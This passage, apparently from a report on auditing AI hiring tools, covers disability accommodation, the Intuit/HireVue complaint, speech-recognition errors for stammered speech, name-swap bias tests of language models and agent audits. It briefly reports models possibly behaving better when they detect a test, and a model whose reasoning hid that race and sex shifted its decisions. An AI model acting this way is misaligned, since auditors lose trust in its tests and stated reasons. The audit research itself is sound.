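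### Measuring the process

An auditor can measure how the employer handles accommodation requests and whether the tool works for people with particular impairments. The auditor needs both measures because each misses something the other covers.

| Measure | What a good result can leave out |
|---|---|
| Share of applicants who receive clear instructions for asking | Whether they dare to ask |
| Time from request to answer | People who gave up before the answer came |
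| Share of requests granted | Whether the change worked |
| Completion and selection rates on the alternative route | People who needed that route and never reached it |
| Accessibility faults, such as a button that a screen reader can't find | Time limits, confusing questions and other barriers outside the code |
| Error rates for atypical speech or movement | Whether the errors changed anyone's score |
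| How well the alternative test predicts performance | Usually unknown, because few people take it |

The grant rate is the easiest of these to inflate. Suppose the company receives 100 requests, grants 80 and refuses 10, while 10 applicants give up waiting. It can report that it granted 89% of the requests it decided. If the auditor asks the 80 applicants whose requests were granted and finds that the change worked for 60 of them, only 60% of all requests led to a usable test. A median response time can also hide long delays. If the median is two days but one applicant in ten waits three weeks, and the interview link expires after five days, the company has in effect refused those applicants.

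Completion rates can count a failure as a success. Shock and Silverman quote a blind person who took a spoken-English test that warned against having other applications open. The company's records would show a completed test, even though the test-taker closed the screen reader, the program that reads the screen aloud, and hired a friend to click the buttons.

The surest way to find such faults is to watch disabled people use the tool. In *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) asked 17 disabled workers, lawyers and law students to try a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview. Participants reported many barriers and mostly thought the assessments failed to measure job-relevant skills. One said it "felt like it was a test of, 'how disabled are you?'" A study this small can show that a barrier exists, since that takes only one blocked user, but not how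 common it is.

Some barriers come from the interview's format. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on conversations with 19 disabled people, nine of whom had taken an AI-scored video interview. One participant sometimes has brain fog and relies on asking interviewers to clarify a question. In a recorded interview there is nobody to ask, and a scan of the web page for accessibility faults wouldn't detect this problem.

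The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. If 20 people take the alternative test and their scores correlate with later performance at 0.36, the figure estimated earlier for the company's model, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.69. Pooling data from several years, or from several employers that use the same alternative, would narrow the interval. The company could also ask current employees to take both versions and check whether they rank people in roughly the same order. When the test is a sample of the job, an expert can compare the tasks directly, without calculating a correlation.

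Large vendors have more data to test with. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study of a hiring assessment that used data on 400,000 people. The study compared candidates who had used accommodations for color blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who hadn't, and found that the vendor's methods for reducing disparities were effective. This is useful evidence about people who got an accommodation, but not about people with the same conditions who didn't ask for one, because they are in the comparison group.

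### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

One current dispute shows how a process can look adequate in its records. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked seasonally since 2019 for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. By her account, she earned a bonus every year and led a team of about 400 tax associates. After the 2023 tax season, her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion. She applied in spring 2024, and in June Intuit asked her to complete a video interview using HireVue's software.

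The email gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew from experience whom to ask, and requested a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software. When she started the interview there was no such option, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. She later received feedback that included the advice to "practice active listening".

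An auditor who looked only at the numbers would find that Intuit answered the request, offered a solution and received a completed interview. Only the missing instructions would count against Intuit. The auditor would learn that the subtitles were missing only by opening the interview or asking D.K.

The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software transcribes and scores spoken answers, and that it probably transcribed D.K.'s answers inaccurately because of her accent. It cites research in which speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also describes an earlier episode in which Intuit's own software couldn't recognize D.K.'s words on customer calls and so reported that she was departing from her script.

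Both companies denied these allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring for this interview. If that is right, the claim about misheard speech is much weaker, but the claim about captions is unaffected. The ACLU, the legal group Public Justice (2025) and others filed the complaint on March 19, 2025, with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. Neither agency appears to have published a finding. Most such charges never lead to a public finding, which is one reason employers have so little guidance on how the ADA applies to these tools.

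### A timed video interview and an applicant who stammers

Suppose the customer-service company's video interview gives applicants 90 seconds to answer each question. Software transcribes the answers and scores them out of 100, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who stammers tells the vendor's help desk in a message that she is worried about the time limit because of her speech. Her message is a request for an accommodation, and the company has to deal with it even if the vendor never passes it on.

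The obvious response is to give her more time, but this helps only if the software understands her. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 openly available speech recognition models on 3,430 recordings of people who stammer. They measured

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript.

The best model had an error rate of 13.85% and the worst 72.76%, measured against what the speakers meant to say. In one recording, the speaker meant "I had therapy" and repeated the start of the last word several times. The best model transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." It got one of the three intended words wrong and added five more, which is an error rate of 200%.

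The ranking changed when Toyin and colleagues used a literal transcript, with every repetition written out. The model that came first, with an error rate of 17.20%, had come fifth on the transcript of intended words. A vendor that quotes one error rate for stammered speech should therefore explain which transcript it used. The intended words are the sensible choice for scoring the content of an answer, since a literal transcript might lead the software to mark the applicant down for repeating herself. The study didn't include fluent speakers, so it can't show how much worse the models do for people who stammer.

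Error rates also don't show what happens to scores. An auditor could find out by asking volunteers who stammer to record three-minute answers, then scoring each answer both complete and cut off at 90 seconds, using the software's transcript and a human one for each version. One volunteer's average scores might look like this.

| | Software transcript | Human transcript |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 seconds | 41 | 52 |
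| Full three minutes | 54 | 66 |

This volunteer passes only with both changes. If the company offered extra time and recorded the request as granted, she would still fail. The test slightly understates the effect of the time limit, because people may stammer more when they know they are being timed.

The company might reply that the job requires fluent speech. That argument fails if the staff answer written messages. If they answer calls, the company would need evidence that the pace of someone's speech affects customers' outcomes, and it would have to consider whether she could do the work with an accommodation, such as somewhat longer calls. Its case would be weaker if the software used her speech patterns to judge something other than her speech. In its guidance, the EEOC describes software that infers problem-solving ability from the way people speak, and considers it unlikely to score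 someone with a speech impediment fairly.

Suppose the company agrees that a recruiter will watch her answers instead. This would take perhaps half an hour of the recruiter's time, so the company could not seriously argue undue hardship. But the recruiter's assessment also has to reach whoever makes the decision. If managers work down a list sorted by the software's score, an applicant without a score may end up at the bottom or be left off it. Employers must give people who receive accommodations equal consideration, so an auditor should trace a few of these applicants through the system.

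### When a model reads about a disability

Information about a disability can also hurt applicants who need no accommodation during the selection process. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies from 2005 to 2020, which found that discrimination against disabled candidates in field experiments with human recruiters was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

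Glazko and colleagues took the real résumé of a disabled graduate student in computer science and made six more versions, adding to each a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student organization connected to a disability. The additions made up less than 7% of the text and should have helped the candidate. They then asked GPT-4, in the role of a hiring manager, to rank each version against the original for a research job, ten times per version. They repeated this with a customized GPT-4 they had instructed to avoid ableist bias and value disability justice.

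| Disability mentioned | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by the customized version |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Choosing by coin toss would rank the stronger résumé first 15 times or fewer in less than one in 10,000 such experiments. GPT-4's explanations often described the disability-related items as a distraction, or concluded that the candidate's research was narrow. The model was also erratic, declaring a tie in only seven of ten trials when it compared two identical copies of the original résumé. Ten trials per disability are too few to compare disabilities reliably, since a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from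 3% to 56%. The study also used only one candidate and one job.

The instructions more than doubled the total but did not help the résumé that mentioned depression. A developer who checked only the total would have missed this.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, ran a much larger test on five small models, with about 102,000 samples in their main experiment. Each model chose among three candidates who differed only in whether they answered yes, answered no or declined to answer when a form asked about disability. In all 16 occupations, all five models favored the candidate who answered no. The order of the other two answers varied. GPT-4o mini chose people who declined to answer even less often than people who disclosed a disability, so declining to answer doesn't reliably protect an applicant.

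The design can exaggerate the effect, because a model that must pick one of three otherwise identical candidates has no other basis for choosing. In real applications, a slight preference might rarely change the outcome. Employers can also avoid this problem by keeping the answers to such forms from the model, which they should do anyway.

Mistral-7B's explanation for one choice was that the candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations". The ADA forbids employers to reject qualified applicants because they need reasonable accommodation. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its decision, but an employer with that sentence in its records would find the sentence hard to defend.

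*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied the wording of 2,820 conversations, written by six models, in which hiring managers discussed a candidate for a teaching or software job. When the profile mentioned a disability, 99.7% of the conversations contained at least one of eight kinds of harmful content, such as treating the person as helpless or as an inspiration. Widely used moderation tools flagged none of it. But the measure is broad enough that 26 of the 60 conversations (43.3%) about a candidate with no stated identity were also counted as containing harmful content. One of the paper's examples of harm is the remark that "with the right tools" disabled people can be as productive as anyone, yet an employer considering an accommodation has to discuss tools. The study doesn't show whom the models would have hired.

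All these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their exact results are weak evidence about a tool that an employer might buy today. But an employer can use the same methods to test its own tool with its own job descriptions.

### Scripted requests and case review

Auditors could also test the accommodation process itself by sending scripted requests. Suppose an auditor sends 100 requests to employers that use the same interview software. In half of them, the applicant asks for a "reasonable accommodation". In the other half, the applicant says only that they stammer and are worried about the time limit. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second receive a useful answer, the difference has a z-score of 3.5. Since both messages are requests under the ADA, this would be good evidence that the process depends on legal vocabulary that many applicants don't have.

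Scripts also find simple faults quickly. ERE's *The Hidden Cost of AI in Hiring* (2026), a summary of a recruiting conference talk, mentions an automated scheduler that couldn't process a request for a captioned video interview instead of a phone interview. One scripted message would have exposed this fault. The same scripts can test an agent that handles requests.

Some argue that only a review of real cases can audit a duty that depends on the person, and they are right about the later stages of a request. A scripted test has to stop when the employer asks for medical documents, unless the tester has the disability. It can't show whether extra time was enough for a particular applicant, whether a refusal was justified, or whether a cheaper change would have worked. D.K.'s request might have passed a scripted test, because Intuit answered it with a specific offer. To judge the offer itself,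 a reviewer would need the case file, the software and the applicant's account of what happened. The best sample would include every refused or withdrawn request and a random selection of the granted ones. Two reviewers would judge each case separately to see how often they agree.

But case review covers only people who managed to ask, and it relies on files that the employer wrote. If 2,000 people take the company's interview and two request an accommodation, a reviewer may find that both requests were handled well, while a tester who tries to make one may discover that the request link doesn't work.

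## Auditing a language model that makes one decision at a time

A company with no hiring records of its own can screen applicants by giving a language model a job description and each application, then asking whether to interview the person. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compares such a model to a human recruiter, because it can rate candidates without learning from a table of past ratings. Auditors usually test these models with an experiment that economists designed for human recruiters.

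### Name-swap tests

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively white or distinctively Black names. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and about 6.5% of those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Keita and colleagues report that a later experiment with 83,000 applications found a gap of 2.1 points.

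Hiring discrimination experiments can't send a recruiter the same résumé under two names, because the recruiter would notice. They compare averages over many applications instead, so they can't show that a particular applicant lost a callback because of her name. A language model normally keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an auditor can submit both versions of a résumé and see whether the decision changes.

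The auditor starts with a set of applications, ideally real ones for the job in question, and removes details that would contradict the identities she plans to test, such as a mention of a husband. She then writes matched versions of each application that differ only in the name, the pronouns or a stated trait. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives examples of other signals, such as membership in a historically Black fraternity. She sends each version to the model in a separate call, using the employer's own instructions, and repeats the calls to see how much the answers vary when the application stays the same. She then compares the decisions across versions, along with any scores the model gives.

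Most pairs get the same decision twice, so only the others carry information about the gap. If b pairs favor one name and c pairs favor the other, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the customer-service company submits 1,000 résumés, each under a man's name and a woman's name. The model passes 370 under both names, 40 only under the man's and 20 only under the woman's. The selection rates are 41% and 39%, and χ² is 19² / 60 = 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test that ignored the pairing would give a z of only 0.9. The impact ratio is 0.95, so a model can respond to sex and still pass the four-fifths rule easily.

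A model's answers can also vary when the name stays the same. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially between identical calls, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always give its most probable answer. Christian and Mazor therefore averaged 50 calls. Gao and colleagues used the same setting but treated each answer as fixed. Random variation should favor each name about equally often, so it probably didn't create the gaps Gao and colleagues found, but it makes the number of changed decisions too high. An auditor can measure the random variation by swapping one white man's name for another's. If that swap changes 50 of 1,000 decisions, the 60 changes in the example are weak evidence about any one applicant, although the split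 of 40 to 20 still shows which sex the model favors.

### What a name swap shows in law

A name-swap test measures something close to disparate treatment, because the auditor holds everything constant except the signal of the protected trait. Plaintiffs can rarely do that with a human manager. Chien and colleagues note that researchers often equate disparate treatment with using a protected variable, but the text given to a language model may have no separate field for race or sex. The swap instead tests how the model responds to the text.

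The test alone doesn't establish disparate treatment, which usually requires intent. Intent is hard to attribute to an employer that didn't know how its model responded to names. An employer that keeps using the model after reading its own audit is in a weaker position, because it knows that the model takes sex into account.

Adverse impact depends on who applies. Suppose a model does not use names but rejects every résumé with a long gap in employment. Of 500 women who apply, 200 (40%) have such a gap, compared with 100 of 500 men (20%). The model selects 60% of the women and 80% of the men, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 6.9. Swapping names changes no decisions, because each résumé keeps its gap. The employer would pass a name-swap test but would still have to show that long gaps predict poor performance.

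If the same model gave women's names a bonus just large enough to offset the gaps, the impact ratio would be 1.0, but a name swap would reveal discrimination against men. Gaebler and colleagues call the name swap a typically conservative measure of disparate impact, which is true of the first model but not this one.

Gaebler and colleagues ran both tests on applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a large Texas school district. GPT-3.5 rated each person from 1 to 5 based on their résumé and interview transcript. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The differences were too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

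For the name swap, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and tested eight models. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios. A simple classifier could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text, so an employer can't assume that hiding names also hides those traits.

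In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure both effects together. They generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race and sex roughly as they do in reality. They divided the difference in models' scores into a part due to education and experience, a part due to names and states, and a direct remainder. In 6 of 120 comparisons, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but canceled each other out, so a comparison of average scores would have missed them.

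Yu and colleagues assume what an employer would have to prove when they call the education and experience part the "business necessity path". Duke Power lost *Griggs* partly over a diploma requirement. The direct remainder is also hard to interpret when a résumé states neither race nor sex, because the model could infer them only from the text. It may partly reflect details lost when the researchers grouped variables into broad categories.

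### Experiments on language models

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond hiring in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa. Combining these with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to answer yes for older people. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt implied it through a name than when it stated it directly. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences.

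Christian and Mazor later found problems in these prompts. Five scenarios were invalid, including one in which "yes" meant suspending the person's account. The wording also varied with the person's traits. In a scenario about military recruits aged 60, the white woman was "elderly", the white man "old" and the white non-binary person "young". Some of the measured bias may therefore have come from the model that wrote the prompts. Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 scenarios with fixed wording and tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Both models favored Black people, so the earlier result for race was probably not due only to the wording.

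*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. Names, work histories, education and skills were assigned at random, so average qualifications were equal across groups. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, the chance of selection relative to white men was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If white men passed at 35%, Black men's selection rate would be about 0.92 times that of Black women.

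Comparing only Black candidates with white ones would have almost hidden this pattern, because the average difference was 0.07 points and not significant at the 5% level. The researchers later repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that every model favored women and most scored Black men lower than white men.

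*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined whether anti-bias instructions work outside a simple test. It used résumés from information technology workers and four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a plain prompt, the gaps between racial groups were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

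Letting the larger commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases don't explain the direction of the gap. The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or sex on the 63 résumés the researchers examined, though its decision on each one changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex.

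Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the parts of open models' internal calculations that track race and sex. An employer that rents a closed model can't do this. The experiment also left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally include, and adding them might change the gaps again.

Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the model gave when the scenario didn't mention race or gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore these traits reduced the average gaps between groups, but it increased the distance between individual answers and those given without the traits from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale. Asking the model how it would have decided without knowing the traits increased the distance to 9.24. Sending a redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model worked better, because the copy never received the information. However,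 redacted versions of real résumés could still reveal race and sex indirectly.

In the largest test of recent models, Gao and colleagues paired white and Black names on 24,024 otherwise identical profiles, matched to real US job postings, and asked 14 models to decide in one word whether to offer a phone screen. GPT-3.5 passed 953 profiles only under the white name and 443 only under the Black one, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Of the 13 models from 2024 to 2026, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Most of these newer models also favored women.

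Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation. They also combine men and women when reporting race gaps, which could hide a penalty for Black men like the one An and colleagues found. They switched off reasoning for the GPT-5 models, so those results may not apply to a tool that uses it.

Two other studies found preferences for men. One of them, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. In more than three million comparisons, the models preferred white or male names in up to 85.1% of cases. That percentage measures how often a group was preferred, not by how much.

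Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Much of this gap came from added descriptions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models acting as a regular recruiter gave men higher estimates, but only one of four acting as a senior expert did.

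### Why the direction of bias differs

| Study | What the model produced | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes or no in 70 situations | Favored non-white people | Favored women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating of teachers | Mostly favored minorities | Favored women |
| An and colleagues | Score for entry-level jobs | Favored Black women over white men, and white men over Black men | Favored women |
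| Wilson and Caliskan | Similarity to a job description | Favored white names | Favored men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision with company details | Favored Black candidates | Favored women |
| Gao and colleagues | Phone-screen decision | GPT-3.5 favored white names, newer models Black names or neither | GPT-3.5 favored men, newer models mostly women |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Inconsistent | Favored men |

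The choice of model can't explain all of these differences, because four of the studies used GPT-3.5. It favored men for phone screens and in salary estimates, but women in scores and ratings. The studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, but the task probably matters too. Asking for a salary estimate encourages the model to reproduce what people earn, and men earn more on average. Choosing whom to interview is closer to the situations in which developers train models not to discriminate.

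That training is the usual explanation for preferences toward women and minorities. An and colleagues suggest in the VoxDev summary that developers may have overcompensated for some biases, and Gao and colleagues offer a similar account. This explanation would also fit the results for embedding models, which usually receive less training of this kind. But none of these experiments compared the same model before and after the training, so the explanation is still a guess.

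The direction of a model's bias matters less in law than in public debate. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, and white firefighters won a claim under it in *Ricci*. An employer can't defend a model that favors women by pointing to other models that favor men.

### Names, wording and changing models

Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, so a gap in results between Emily and Lakisha may partly reflect assumptions about class. That makes the gap harder to explain, but it is still objectionable, because a company would struggle to justify rejecting people whose names sound poor, particularly if most of them are Black. Using many names per group at least prevents one unusual name from deciding the result. Wilson and Caliskan found that a name's frequency affected selection, as did the length of the document.

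A model may also fail to recognize the group that a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of their résumés. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. Finding no gap for Native American applicants would therefore be weak evidence of equal treatment. Auditors outside the United States need name lists suited to their own countries. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an Indian study in which swapping names associated with gender, caste and region had no significant effect, and another in which models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names.

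Small changes in the prompt can alter the result, so an auditor should test several wordings. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, and the pattern held in all four variants. Karvonen and Marks got much larger changes by adding information, which suggests that testing the employer's actual prompt is more important than testing paraphrases. When a model compares two candidates side by side, it may also favor the candidate in one position. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which Rozado tested 22 models for both position bias and gender bias. Auditors can cancel out position bias by presenting every pair in both orders.

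A model may also detect that it is being tested. Gao and colleagues took their names partly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists, which have been public for two decades and probably appear in the training data of every large model, so a bare profile with one of those names looks like a discrimination experiment. Karvonen and Marks found bias after adding realistic detail, which is consistent with models behaving better when they detect a test, but the added detail could have changed the decisions for other reasons. Auditors could make a test harder to detect by using real applications and new names, and by mixing their calls in with the employer's ordinary traffic.

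The vendor may replace the model after the audit. In the Gao study, OpenAI's models went from a 2.12-point gap favoring white names to a 0.61-point gap favoring Black names, then to no clear gap, so auditing one of them would tell an employer little about its successor. The employer can ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available, and can repeat the test before every change. If swapping names changes about 6% of decisions, the auditor needs about 1,200 name-swapped pairs of applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, and about 13,000 pairs for a 0.6-point gap.

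### Auditing every decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing each applicant's own case. The auditor changes the applicant's protected traits and their close proxies to those of a privileged group, asks the system for a new score and calculates

shift = actual score − score at the privileged baseline.

If the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision for human review. A rejected applicant could then learn something about her own case that she couldn't learn from an impact ratio. The audit needs only two scores per person.

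Barach tested the method on a simple model he had trained on the Adult income dataset, with sex, race and age among its inputs. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people who would have passed at the baseline, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group. But the method uses the same calculation to define who was harmed and to find them, so the comparison shows only that it sorts cases efficiently by its own definition of harm, and a court might use a different definition.

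The flagged decisions also need checking. Barach's audit flagged 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% of decisions were rejections of people who would have passed at the baseline. The other 7.1% were passes that would have been rejections at the baseline, and they made up more than half of all passes. This is strange for a baseline meant to represent privilege. One possible reason is that Barach counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, although they tend to earn more than younger people.

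Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours also differed between men and women. The model that rejects people with employment gaps would be an extreme case of the same problem, with an impact ratio of 0.75 and no flagged decisions to correct.

Applying the method to a language model is harder, because an auditor has to rewrite the text and may miss a proxy, such as a college. The model's decisions can also vary at random. If it passes a borderline applicant half the time regardless of her name, one call under each name will produce different decisions half the time. If it passes her 45% of the time as Emily and 55% as Greg, the auditor needs about 390 calls under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The method is a reasonable way to choose cases for review if the auditor repeats the calls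 before telling an applicant that she lost an interview because of her name.

### What carries over from the employment audit

When a language model only scores or selects applicants, most of the employment audit applies unchanged. The employer can record each application and result, and an auditor can calculate impact ratios and significance tests for each position at the cut-off in use. The audited practice includes the instructions and documents the model receives, so a rewritten prompt should count as a new selection procedure. The cut-off needs particular care because GPT-3.5's most common scores in An and colleagues' experiment were multiples of five, so raising it from 80 to 81 could reject a large group of applicants who all scored 80.

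The company also needs the same validation study as before. Gaebler and colleagues thought GPT-3.5's ratings looked plausible on informal inspection, but they didn't test whether the higher-rated applicants became better teachers. A general-purpose model usually hasn't been trained on the employer's performance records, so the company has to collect scores and later outcomes itself.

Searching for a less discriminatory alternative may be easier, because the company can change an instruction, leave out employment dates or try another model without training anything. It can then compare the versions' disparities and predictive validity on fresh applications. For individual accommodation, the company must review requests and outcomes as it would with any other screening tool.

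If the model also writes a summary for a recruiter, an auditor would need to do more than compare scores. The auditor would also need to give matched summaries to different recruiters and compare whom they choose to interview. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, mostly echoing descriptions the researchers had inserted.

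## Auditing an agent with open-ended tasks

A language model that screens résumés makes the same kind of decision about every applicant, so an auditor can count the results. An agent may instead receive a goal, such as finding good customer-service staff, and choose where to search, whom to contact and when to stop. Its trace, the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and outputs, can contain hundreds of small choices, any of which might disadvantage someone.

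### What the metrics presuppose

The metrics for hiring tests require a particular practice, a pool of comparable people, an outcome that is clearly better to get than to miss, knowledge of each person's group, and a purpose that could justify a disparity. Suppose the customer-service company uses one agent to find and contact possible candidates and another to handle accommodation requests. Some of its new employees also ask an AI assistant to help them find a home.

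| Presupposition | Agent that contacts candidates | Housing assistant | Agent that handles accommodation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable practice | Partly, because its searches change from run to run | Partly, because its advice depends on the conversation | Yes, the handling of requests |
| Comparable people | No, because nobody has applied | No, because users want different things | No, because people need different changes |
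| Plainly favorable outcome | Mostly, a message about a job | No, a list of neighborhoods | Partly, because a granted change may not work |
| Known groups | Rarely | Only if users mention them | Often for disability, rarely for race |
| Purpose that could justify a disparity | Yes, filling the job | Unclear, because each user sets the goal | No, because the duty is owed to each person |

For the agent that contacts candidates, the missing pool is the biggest problem. Suppose a professional network lists 5,000 women and 5,000 men with customer-service experience. The agent runs some searches, opens the profiles of 240 women and 560 men, and writes to 60 of the women and 140 of the men. It contacted a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men whose profiles it opened, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But it contacted 1.2% of all the women listed and 2.8% of all the men, a ratio of 0.43. The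 searches caused the whole disparity, so an auditor who started from the opened profiles would miss it. The ratio of 0.43 could also be misleading, because the larger pool includes people who live too far away or don't want a new job.

The housing assistant doesn't select or reject anyone. A Black user who gets a list of mostly Black neighborhoods may want to live there, or may have wanted the list a white user with the same budget would get. The company can validate a hiring test against job performance, but no comparable record shows which neighborhood was right for a user.

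Nearly everyone who writes to the accommodation agent has a disability, so the auditor has no comparison group of people without disabilities. The auditor could compare grant rates by race or sex, but equal rates wouldn't show that any particular person received an accommodation that worked.

### The design of AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote synthetic profiles without demographic details and submitted each one under six names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For hiring, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and scored them from 0 to 100. For lending, it approved or declined the loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. For triage, it decided whether to escalate the case and chose one of five urgency levels.

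The researchers varied how much the model had to do before deciding. In one condition it decided directly. In others it reasoned step by step, imagined an advocate and a skeptic debating the case, or could request one more piece of information. As a control, they added an instruction that was the same length as the reasoning instruction but didn't call for reasoning.

They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They report results in all three areas only for Haiku and Llama.

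### Why six groups differ more than two runs

Models give varying answers to identical inputs, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the names from noise. In an earlier draft, they took the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile, then divided the average gap by the average difference between two runs of the same input. They read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. Almost all of that apparent disparity arose because the range of six scores is usually wider than the range of two, even when names have no effect.

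To see why, suppose the names have no effect, so that all scores for a profile are random draws from one distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x. A point x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k scores are at or below it, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. The spread is the length of the stretch of points between the lowest and highest scores, so the expected spread is the sum of these probabilities along the whole scale:

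expected spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six, which is 2.25 times as large. If identical calls vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs will differ by 5.6 points on average and six will span 12.7, even with no bias. Dividing the draft's 2.4 by 2.25 leaves 1.07.

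Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If the model passes a weak profile 10% of the time regardless of the name on it, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶), 2.6 times as often.

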